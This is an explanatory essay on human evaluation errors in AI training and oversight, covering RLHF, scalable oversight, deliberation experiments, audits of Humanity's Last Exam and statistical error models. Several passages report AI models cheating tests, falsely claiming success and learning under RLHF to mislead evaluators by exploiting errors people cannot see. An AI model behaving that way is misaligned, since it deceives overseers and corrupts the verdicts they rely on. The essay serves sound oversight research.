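# Predicting human evaluation errors where no one can check the answer

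## What human evaluation error is and why anyone would extrapolate it

Human evaluation error is the gap between an evaluator's verdict on an AI system's output and the correct verdict. An evaluator is any person who judges whether an output is correct or good, and may approve a faulty answer or reject a sound one. Developers use these verdicts to train AI systems and to measure them, so a mistake can affect both a system's behaviour and its scores. People can find some mistakes by spending more time on the case or asking an expert, but on the hardest cases no one can tell whether the verdict was right. Researchers therefore want to know whether the errors they can find predict the errors on those cases.

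### How verdicts train and measure AI systems

The best-known way to train a model on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between pieces of text and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score any text by how good people would find it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The score is a proxy, an estimate of what evaluators would approve. RLHF is now only one part of training. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correct answers directly, without human verdicts.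 Human verdicts matter most where no such check exists. People also use human verdicts to rank finished systems, for instance on Arena, a platform where users compare anonymous answers head to head.

Evaluators' verdicts get worse as tasks get harder, partly for mundane reasons. Evaluators who earn a fixed sum per example have an incentive to cut corners, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, and some pass the work to chatbots. Evaluators may also see too little. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI system had to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. In other cases, evaluators see everything but lack the knowledge to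 judge it, as when someone reads a program and cannot tell whether it will run.

Even experts can miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, in which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct ratings. Noticing a problem did not always lead them to change their verdict. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's rating was wrong and 17% where it was right. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than errors a system makes on its own, so the 44% rate can't be assumed to hold in ordinary use.

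In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect more capable systems to produce more elaborate work, such as complicated experiments, that reviewers will struggle to assess. They also note that misleading output seems to increase as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

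The general problem is called scalable oversight, a term whose meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) introduced it with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The developers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail. They can't check every training example that thoroughly, so they rely on easier signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for supervision that stays reliable even after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance. At that point, people may be unable to reach a thorough verdict however much time they spend.

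### Random and systematic error

Suppose a summary deserves 6 points out of 10 and a hundred evaluators score it independently. Their scores scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of the hundred scores has a standard deviation of 2/√100 = 0.2 points, so it will almost certainly land between 5.5 and 6.5. This is random error, and averaging more scores reduces it.

Now suppose the summary has a confident tone that leads every evaluator to award 1.5 points too many. The average settles near 7.5. With ten thousand evaluators, it would be within a few hundredths of a point of 7.5 but no closer to the correct score of 6. An error that recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case is a systematic error, and averaging does not remove it.

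Averaging can make errors more likely when verdicts are yes-or-no. If each of a hundred evaluators has a 60% chance of judging a program correctly, the majority will be right about 97 times in 100. If the program contains a trap that lowers each evaluator's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 97 times in 100. The vote splits roughly sixty to forty in both cases, so you can't tell from the count which case you're in. When all the available evaluators make a shared error, comparing their verdicts won't reveal it.

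Training a model on many labels works somewhat like averaging them. A neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from labels that are mostly wrong, as long as the correct label is still the most common one for each digit. Random error therefore mainly increases the number of labels needed, while systematic error changes what the network learns. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that a procedure that consults people can reduce the effect of random error by sampling more answers, but has to find different questions to ask where people are systematically wrong.

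Extra effort by evaluators does not always correct their errors. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave participants long answers written by an AI system and let them check the claims online. The participants knew the system was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

### Three zones of difficulty

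Comparing two verdicts on the same case can help locate errors. An evaluator gives a quick verdict under ordinary limits of time and help. A deliberated verdict comes after much more time, research, discussion or expert advice. Either may differ from the true answer, which is what is correct whether or not anyone can establish it.

Quick verdicts are nearly always right on easy cases. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus.

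Quick verdicts on moderately hard cases are often wrong, but deliberation can establish the true answer. Bowman and colleagues created such cases by giving people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without an AI assistant, four of the five participants got 49% right. The fifth got 89%, which shows that a case's difficulty depends on who judges it.

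In uncheckable cases, even the best available deliberation cannot establish the true answer. A plausible example is whether a very capable AI system would behave safely in a dangerous situation. Researchers cannot responsibly put the system in that situation to find out, so they have to judge from indirect evidence, and a mistake may stay hidden until it does harm. Nothing marks a case as uncheckable, and a panel can deliberate on one for a month, reach a confident consensus and still be wrong.

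To predict errors on cases no one can check, researchers first collect quick and deliberated verdicts on moderately hard cases. Where the two disagree, they treat the deliberated verdict as correct and count the quick one as an error. They then look for a pattern in the errors. For example, deliberation might overturn 30% of quick approvals when the answer came with a long list of references and 10% when it did not. A rule fitted to known errors and used to predict how likely a verdict is to be wrong is called an error model. Researchers then apply the model to the uncheckable cases, so in this example they would trust approvals of heavily referenced answers less there too.

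One reason to extrapolate from checkable cases to uncheckable ones is that the same people judge both, with the same habits of attention. If a long list of references impresses them when the answer is checkable, it probably impresses them when it is not. Another reason is that no one can measure an error rate directly without true answers to compare against. Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, gives a third reason in an essay on inferring what people want from what they do. He argues that a perfectly accurate model of human decisions only lets an AI system imitate humans. To do better than people, the system needs some account of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. He doubts that anyone can easily supply one. Simple error models have worked in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but he expects them to fail for tasks like designing a city.

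Much of the experimental work on scalable oversight already relies on a similar extrapolation. In the sandwiching design that Bowman and colleagues adopted, non-experts supervise an AI system that knows more than they do, and experts look at the result only at the end. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes the underlying hope that methods which succeed where experts can check will also succeed where no expert exists.

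There is already some reason for caution about that hope. Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an unreliable AI assistant beat both the assistant's score and their own unaided scores. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain could have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the assistant when they didn't. That strategy depends on people knowing things the system doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as systems improve. The gain on checkable questions was real, but some of the human knowledge that produced it may be missing on questions no one can check.

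### The available reward and the true reward

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a 2025 list of open problems, distinguishes two rewards. R is the reward available for training, for example whether human annotators judge an answer correct. R\* is the true reward, in this example whether the answer is correct, and developers have no access to it. The evaluation error is R − R\*, which is positive when evaluators score an answer too high and negative when they score it too low.

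The difference between R and R\* does harm mainly when the model in training can predict it. Suppose a question has two possible answers. Answer A deserves 8 points and evaluators give it 8, so R − R\* = 0. Answer B deserves 3, but its flaw lies where evaluators seldom look, and they give it 9, so R − R\* = 6. A model that can't predict where evaluators make mistakes would expect about the same error on both answers, so it would do best to give the better one, but a model that can predict the error on B would score higher by giving B. Anthropic compares the second model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write what earns high marks while knowing that it is flawed.

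The model doesn't need to intend to deceive. RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if answers like B turn up during training, they become more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports this happening under a standard training procedure, which made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. After training, evaluators with three to ten minutes per case approved more incorrect answers, and false positives rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

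An error model is an estimate of R − R\*. Subtracting a good estimate from R would give a reward closer to R\*, and Anthropic hopes researchers will find a way to build such a reward. A poor estimate leaves some of the error in the reward. If developers fitted the error model on moderately hard cases and it fails on uncheckable ones, no one can see the error that remains, but an AI model that predicts human error better than the developers do can still exploit it.

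The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists sources of systematic error in human evaluation, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. The agenda assumes that the model has more expertise than its evaluators and any AI assistants who advise them. It also assumes that each output has a quality that someone could in theory know, even if no one can discern it at the time. Without that second assumption, evaluators could disagree but none of them could be wrong. The agenda then asks how to organize the evaluation so that the trained model's outputs are actually good. Possible remedies include weighting verdicts by the evaluator's confidence, letting evaluators confer, and giving them longer to think. Whether the extra time is worthwhile is an open question, because slower evaluation produces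 fewer verdicts to train on.

### Three uses of an error pattern

How good an error model has to be depends on what developers want from it. Imagine 1,000 verdicts, of which 200 are wrong.

To correct the verdicts, developers need to know which 200 are wrong and what should replace them. Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believed. If the evaluator praised the robot because the hand seemed to hold the ball, the praise counts in favour of grasping, whether or not the hand held it. But they show that even exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs can leave the evaluator's values ambiguous, and they do not expect exact knowledge in practice. A bad correction can also make correct verdicts wrong.

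To choose which cases to train on, developers need only a subset of verdicts, say 400, that contains very few errors. They can use cases with known answers to test whether their selection method produces such a subset. They still don't know whether a model trained on easy cases with reliable labels will perform well on hard ones (easy-to-hard generalization).

To set a limit on how much error a procedure must tolerate, developers only need to be confident that at most 200 verdicts are wrong. They don't need to know which ones are wrong or what the right answers are. But the limit has to hold for the questions people will actually answer in the procedure, which may be quite different from the questions used to measure it.

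The first step is to find errors, which requires deciding when a deliberated verdict can stand in for the true answer. Researchers can then build a model of the errors and test it on harder cases whose answers they know but have held back. They can use statistics to work out how much success on these cases implies about cases no one can check. Where the error predictions fail, developers can train only on cases that people judge well, or train on flawed verdicts and rely on a stronger model to become more accurate than its supervisor (weak-to-strong generalization). They must also account for how training changes the errors, and they can design evaluation to tolerate a limited number of errors in unknown places.

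## Using careful deliberation to find the errors

A verdict reached after careful deliberation can stand in for the true answer only if the extra effort gives evaluators something they lacked at first, such as time to finish a calculation, a document they hadn't read, or a specialist's knowledge. Each kind of effort corrects only some mistakes, so the choice of method partly determines which errors researchers find.

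### Ways to get a better verdict

The easiest method is to give the same evaluator more time. A few extra minutes are often enough to catch an arithmetic slip or a skipped sentence. But more time alone adds no information, and an evaluator who has already answered may spend it defending that answer.

Research tools give evaluators more information but take much more time. Ought, a research organisation that has studied how machine learning could support human deliberation, estimates in *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single judgement could take five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, 1,000 judgements would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. Research catches factual errors if a reliable source exists and the evaluator finds it. It can also entrench a mistake, as it did in the *Confirmation bias* experiment.

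Experts can notice problems that a layperson would not think to look up, and several experts who work separately can check one another. Suppose three experts are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes all come from the same outdated textbook, they could all be wrong on the same 20%.

It helps if the experts also mark where the error is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments on overseeing AI only test whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution. If a proof has a false step on line 12, a judge who rejects it because it looks too short is right by luck, and fitting an error model to that verdict would teach us nothing about false steps. *FindTheFlaws* therefore supplies long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and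 the invented language Lojban, with experts' notes on the specific errors. Few datasets have such notes because they are slow and expensive to produce.

Discussion lets one person's observation correct everyone else. If only one member of a panel of three knows that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, she needs a chance to say so before the panel votes. But once the members have talked, their agreement no longer counts as three separate pieces of evidence, because two of them may have followed the third. Panels can keep most of the benefits of both discussion and independent judgment by having each member write down a verdict before the discussion and another after it. An AI system can also point out errors to evaluators. *FindTheFlaws* cites an earlier experiment in which evaluators who saw AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws, although AI help can introduce new biases.

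Finally, when a test has an answer key, auditors can solve the questions again and compare their answers with the key. An audit takes about as much expert time as a careful first attempt, and it is the only one of these methods meant to find mistakes by the experts who supplied the key.

### Quick and slow verdicts on the same questions

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Ought tried to collect quick and slow judgements on a large scale, gathering some 25,000 from more than 800 people. They wanted to train an algorithm to predict a person's slow judgement from many quick judgements and a few slow ones, which are more expensive to collect.

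The researchers used two tasks. In the first, participants made Fermi comparisons, which require rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. For example, they judged whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. In the second, participants judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The researchers worked out the Fermi answers themselves. For the political statements, they relied on the verdicts of PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers, which were themselves the result of deliberation.

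Participants answered each question three times, giving a probability each time. On a Fermi question they had 15 seconds for the first answer, a further 60 to revise it and another 180 to revise it again. The limits for PolitiFact statements were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could move on early, so some "slow" judgements took less than half a minute.

Evans and colleagues scored answers by squared error. If a statement is true and someone gives it a probability of 0.8, the error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. Slow judgements were more accurate on average than quick ones, but the researchers had hoped for a bigger difference. They show the comparison as a chart of participants' scores and give no average for the quick judgements.

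One of the baselines gives the average error of the slow judgements. It is an imaginary algorithm that knows every true answer and predicts that people will give it with full confidence. Its prediction error is the average squared distance between people's slow judgements and the truth, so it equals their own error. This error is 0.216 on the Fermi questions and 0.242 on the PolitiFact statements. Someone who answered 50% every time would have an error of 0.25, so participants did only slightly better than that, even with up to eight minutes and a search engine.

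People's slow judgements were also overconfident. With more time, people moved away from 50% in both directions, and their slow answers on Fermi questions had an average squared distance from 50% of 0.138. If their probabilities had matched how often they were right, answers that confident would have had an average squared error of about 0.25 − 0.138 = 0.112, roughly half their actual error. Researchers who treated these slow judgements as the true answers would have marked many correct quick judgements as errors.

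Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset was a poor testing ground, for three reasons. Quick and slow judgements were too similar, which left few corrections to learn from. The median participant answered only five questions, so the researchers couldn't separate skill from luck or rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally accurate. And with fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the algorithms couldn't learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

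These problems affected the prediction results. The best algorithm on Fermi questions used all the judgements on a question, but not its wording or who had answered. Its squared error in predicting slow judgements was 0.098, compared with 0.138 for always guessing 50%. When the researchers hid the slow judgements for 97% of the training examples, the error rose only to 0.114, so quick judgements did help predict slow ones. But the neural networks designed to learn about individual people and questions did little or no better than guessing 50%.

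Language models have improved greatly since 2018 and could probably make much better use of the wording, but they would not make people's slow judgements more accurate. To improve those judgements, Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more thought and research, and in which each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly. They also suggest practice questions, many more judgements per person, and a record of the steps people take, such as their web searches.

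### Biases that more thought does and doesn't remove

Psychologists have studied whether people lose well-known biases when they think for longer. Most of the earlier experiments compared people who had to hurry with people who took their time, and the hurried group did worse. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) point out in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking* that this result is ambiguous, because slowing down may have helped one group or hurrying may have harmed the other. Their experiment, with 1,706 participants, added a control group who worked at their own pace. Other groups had to answer fast, had to answer slowly, did some of each, or earned money for correct answers.

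The test problems covered six biases in statistical reasoning, of which the best known is the conjunction fallacy. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most rate "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The other biases included base rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and denominator neglect (preferring 9 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 9 is more than 1).

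At least a day earlier, the participants had answered easier versions of the same problems, and these versions had no tempting wrong answer. In one, Sally owns a car, and participants ranked the chances that it has Bluetooth speakers, that it is green, and that it has Bluetooth speakers and is green. Someone who ranks the combination last has at least some grasp of the rule needed for the Linda problem.

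Lawson and colleagues found clear evidence that hurrying made people less accurate. The evidence that slowing down helped more than working at one's own pace was inconclusive, and the benefit was small. Paying people for accuracy also helped slightly. People did better on a problem when they knew the rule for it, even after accounting for their knowledge of the other rules.

The quick verdicts used as a control should come from people working at the usual pace, with the usual help. If researchers give people 15 seconds for a task on which evaluators normally spend three minutes, many of the errors they find will be caused by rushing and will seldom occur in evaluators' normal work.

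Lawson and colleagues sort people into three groups by what they know. Experts may give the right answer at once. People who don't know the relevant rule will be wrong however long they take, and may just apply the wrong method more carefully. Extra time should help only people who know the rule but need a while to recall and apply it. Comparing a person's quick and deliberated verdicts will therefore mostly reveal errors from this last group.

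Higher stakes, like extra time, help only to a limited extent. Lawson and colleagues describe an experiment in Nairobi by Enke and co-authors, who offered participants the equivalent of a month's salary for correct answers. Participants spent much longer on the problems, but their success rate hardly changed on five of the six tasks. Base rate neglect persisted, and so did anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short, simple arithmetic puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Success rose from about 35% to 48%, so more than half of the answers were still wrong.

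According to the studies that Lawson and colleagues review, people who score well on that test are less prone to the conjunction fallacy and to framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are described in different words). But they are no less prone to anchoring, or to believing that they are less biased than other people. These studies compare different people, so they can't show what would happen if one person thought for longer. For example, high scorers make better use of base rates, but offering the participants in Nairobi a month's salary did little to make them use base rates.

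The experiments suggest that effort helps a person correct a tempting first answer when they already have the means to see that it is wrong, but does little to reduce anchoring or make up for rules they never learned. Lawson and colleagues warn against applying their own results beyond this kind of statistical puzzle. People who evaluate AI systems can also look things up and consult colleagues, which the participants could not. But people who lack a rule often don't know that they lack it, so they don't know to look it up.

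### Errors in a test written by experts

If missing knowledge is the problem, experts should do better. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) gives some idea of how much better. It has 2,500 very hard questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and the answer key, and competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes how the organisers chose the questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading AI models. If the models failed, people with graduate degrees in the field reviewed the question, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

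This selection process tends to concentrate questions whose answer keys are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a mistake in the key, and the AI models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound ones, 190 sound questions survive. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions survive too, because even a correct answer won't match the key. The share of faulty keys therefore rises from 5% to about 21% (50 out of 240) before any human reviewer sees a question. Any project that looks for hard cases by collecting the ones that strong AI models seem to get wrong will have the same problem.

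Human reviewers could have removed the faulty questions, but they had little time. Their instructions did not require them to check a worked solution fully if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI for scientific research, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its staff combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with the published literature. They judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

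The organisers of HLE also ran audits and found lower rates of disagreement. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would have been 25% if they had counted a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented, so the counting rule may explain part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%.

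A panel can reject an answer when any one expert objects or only when a majority does, and neither rule is obviously right. Suppose three experts judge independently, and each objects to 5% of sound answers and notices half of the real errors. If one objection is enough, the panel will catch 87.5% of the real errors but also reject 14% of the sound answers. If two are needed, it will reject fewer than 1% of the sound answers but miss half of the real errors. A majority rule is especially likely to miss an error when only one member of the panel has the knowledge needed to see it.

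The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, February 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside experts checked every question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models attempted each question repeatedly. Staff experts then weighed the evidence and accepted 668 questions (27%) without changes. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, AI models suggested more, and staff experts chose among these or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%), and the remaining 689 (28%) were still uncertain.

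Some of the 1,143 revised questions had a correct answer with a faulty explanation, so that figure is not a count of wrong answers. Most of the faulty answers were plainly wrong, and a few were incomplete or badly formatted. In biology and medicine, 97% of the faulty answers were plainly wrong.

A knowledgeable person could easily make many of the mistakes. One question was about a technique in which one AI model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The answer key had a rate below 100%, because small differences in how chips do the arithmetic can make the two copies disagree slightly. The auditors corrected it to exactly 100%, because the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware. In a geometry question, the key had a plausible formula, but the auditors worked through small cases and found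 that it was wrong.

After the repairs, AI models scored much higher. On questions whose problem or answer was changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from 14% to 52%. This is weaker evidence that the repairs were correct because AI models also helped make them. An expert who was unsure between two answers may have chosen the one the models gave, which would raise the score whether or not that answer was right.

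### Where deliberation stopped

Zhai and colleagues left 689 questions (28%) unsettled after deliberation. They did this if a decision would have required unusual assumptions, an outside authority or knowledge that their experts didn't have, or if the experts continued to disagree. Few projects measure how often deliberation fails to settle a question, because most force a verdict on every case. The 28% is specific to this procedure and these experts.

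The 28% of questions left uncertain is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share that are uncheckable, and a different procedure would have produced a different figure. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and they tended to leave questions from other fields in the uncertain group. They also labelled each uncertain question with the kind of expertise that might settle it. Some of the 689 are therefore probably moderately hard questions that the right specialist could settle, while others may be uncheckable. Some of the 1,811 accepted or revised questions may also contain mistakes that every expert missed.

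The uncertain questions cluster in particular subjects. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the auditors labelled 37% of the mathematics answers wrong and left only about 4% uncertain. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers uncertain.

The contrast is even sharper for the worked solutions. The auditors marked 66% of the mathematics solutions as wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they marked almost none as wrong and left about three-quarters uncertain. An error model fitted to the confirmed errors would predict that mathematicians make frequent mistakes and humanities scholars make very few. A much more likely explanation is that mistakes in mathematics are easier to prove. If researchers drop the uncertain cases or count them as correct, their model will predict the fewest errors in the fields where people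 are least able to find them.

### Errors that survive deliberation

Deliberation gives us a sample of only the errors it can find, and that sample can mislead. Suppose evaluators make 1,000 quick yes-or-no verdicts and get 300 wrong. They got 200 of these wrong because they were in a hurry, and a deliberating panel corrects them. They got the other 100 wrong because they lacked knowledge that the panel also lacks, so the panel repeats the mistake. The panel also changes 20 correct verdicts to incorrect ones.

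Researchers who compare the two sets of verdicts will see 220 disagreements and estimate an error rate of 22%. The true rate is 30%. In general, for yes-or-no verdicts,

share of disagreements = quick error rate + deliberated error rate − 2 × share of cases where both are wrong.

With these numbers, that is 30% + 12% − 2 × 10% = 22%. Researchers can observe only the 22%. To learn anything about the 10%, the errors that both rounds share, they need additional assumptions or another source of truth.

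The mix of errors is as misleading as the rate. Of the 220 apparent errors, 200 come from haste, 20 are not errors, and none come from missing knowledge. An error model fitted to them might learn that people go wrong on long answers late in the day, which could describe the 200 haste errors very well and help correct more of the same kind. But uncheckable cases are hard largely because people lack the knowledge to judge them, so errors from missing knowledge are probably more common there, and the model was fitted to no examples of those.

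Even if the mix of errors changes, a model of hasty errors may partly predict errors from missing knowledge, provided that the features that cause hasty errors also make missing knowledge harder to notice. For example, a confident tone could discourage evaluators both from reading carefully and from doubting their own expertise. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, because more deliberation of the same kind would find more of the same errors.

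### Checking the deliberated verdicts

Researchers can check how far to trust their deliberated verdicts before fitting a model to them. The simplest check is to have a second panel judge some of the cases again without seeing the quick verdict or the first panel's conclusion. The cases should be a random sample that includes many on which the quick and deliberated verdicts agreed, because a panel that sees only disagreements will miss any mistake that both verdicts share.

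The next step is to count how often the second panel overturns the first. If each panel is wrong at rate e and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 2e(1 − e) of yes-or-no cases. An overturn rate of 15% implies that each panel is wrong about 8% of the time, and a rate of 3% implies about 1.5%. If the panels share some mistakes, the true error rate is higher than this calculation suggests, so a low overturn rate is only weak evidence that the deliberated verdicts are right. A high rate is still good evidence that they are unreliable.

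The second panel should differ from the first in ways that matter to the case. Three more chemists from the same department will probably repeat what the first three believed. A chemist who trained elsewhere, or a statistician who ignores the chemistry and recalculates the numbers, is more likely to notice something new. In the geometry question from HLE, the auditors found the error by counting small cases, a different method from the one used to produce the answer key.

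Researchers can also test whether a panel has the knowledge a case requires, using the same method as the question about Sally's car. Suppose a panel has to decide whether a medical AI system interpreted a positive test result correctly. Researchers could first ask its members a simple question about how a disease's rarity affects what a positive result means. If the members get that wrong, their agreement on the harder case is weak evidence that they are right, even after a week of discussion.

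A more direct test uses cases whose answers do not come from human judgement. A panel could predict whether a program will crash before anyone runs it, or what an experiment will show before the laboratory releases the data. The errors that remain after the panel deliberates are the kind that other methods miss, so even a few are worth collecting. Researchers should keep them separate from the errors that deliberation corrected, because the two groups may follow different patterns.

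## Building a model of the errors

An error model estimates the following probability, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(quick verdict is wrong | features of the case, features of the evaluator)

Features of the case might include its subject, its length and how confidently the AI system wrote its answer. Features of the evaluator might include training, experience and the time available. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of the verdicts it gives a 30% chance of error will be wrong.

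Predicting a verdict is easier than predicting an error. *TellOnce* (2026) tested a simulated user on records of five AI researchers working with coding agents. Where a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user's correction identified the researcher's concern 67% of the time. But a correction shows only what the researcher wanted, and the researcher may have been mistaken. Likewise, if a model predicts with 95% confidence that an evaluator will approve a proof, the chance of an error is 5% if the proof is sound and 95% if it is flawed, and no one knows which figure applies when the proof can't be checked.

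### Which features predict mistakes

Chess is a good place to study human error because computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with six or fewer pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a win or a draw. They took 600,000 moves from online games in which each player had three minutes, selecting them so that half were blunders and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model using only the players' ratings was right 55% of the time, and one using only the time left was right 53%. A model using only the position's difficulty was right 75% of the time, and adding the ratings and the time left did not improve it.

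Most of that accuracy came from one number, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Raising that share by 0.2, for example from 12 to 16 of 20 legal moves, increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, even though a player rated 1800 will almost always beat one rated 1200.

Researchers can calculate this share only if they already know which moves are correct, so for uncheckable cases they would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answer. One candidate is how long the evaluator took. Anderson and colleagues found that players blundered more often on moves they had spent longer on, probably because they slowed down when they didn't know what to do. An unusually slow verdict may therefore be more likely to be wrong, even if the extra time improved it slightly.

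### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that examiners use to measure students and questions on the same scale. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

An evaluator has a 50% chance of a correct verdict when her ability equals the case's difficulty, an 88% chance when her ability is two points higher, and a 12% chance when it is two points lower. If her ability is 1 and she judges three cases with difficulties of −1, 1 and 3, her chances are 88%, 50% and 12%, so she should get 1.5 right on average.

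To estimate these numbers, researchers make a table with a row for each evaluator and a column for each case, and mark which verdicts were correct. They look for the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable. One way is to guess every number, then adjust the guesses until the predicted totals match the actual ones. If the evaluator above got two cases right instead of the predicted 1.5, her estimated ability goes up. If fewer people than predicted got a case right, the case's estimated difficulty goes up. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects the prediction, so researchers must fix a zero point, for instance by setting the average difficulty to 0. When each person has judged only a few cases, this procedure gives biased estimates. A common remedy is to assume that abilities follow a bell curve and estimate the difficulties first.

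The formula implies that more ability always helps, which isn't true even in chess. Anderson and colleagues found several common positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A model called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, can represent such cases. It multiplies ability by a number for how easy the case is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

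At an easiness of 0, everyone has a 50% chance. At −1, someone with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance and someone with an ability of 2 has only 12%.

The choice of formula matters most on the hardest cases. If difficulty exceeds ability by four points, the Rasch model gives a 2% chance of a correct verdict, so the opposite of the verdict would almost certainly be true. But people who are lost on a yes-or-no question may guess. A common variant of the model therefore sets a floor of 50%, which raises the chance to 51% and makes the verdict nearly uninformative. On cases that people usually get right, the two formulas fit the data almost equally well, so researchers who have only such cases can't tell which one to extrapolate.

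### Inferring error rates without an answer key

The Rasch model needs to know which verdicts were correct. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that doesn't. They wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain mistakes, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Their method infers each person's error rates from how often people agree. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people's facial expressions, lists the steps:

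1. Estimate the most likely answer to each case from everyone's verdicts.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each evaluator's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

In step 3, the probability of each possible answer k is proportional to

(share of cases whose answer is k) × (probability of evaluator 1's verdict if the answer is k) × (probability of evaluator 2's verdict if the answer is k) × …

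For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cara judge 100 programs, about half of them faulty. Ana agrees with the majority on 95 programs, Ben on 90 and Cara on 60, so their provisional accuracies are 95%, 90% and 60%. Now take a program that Ana rejects and the other two approve. If it is faulty, Ana is right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.038. If it is sound, the probability is 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.027. The program therefore has a 58% probability of being faulty, so Ana's judgment outweighs the other two. Recalculating everyone's accuracy from the new answers gives 95%, 89% and 55% for the next round.

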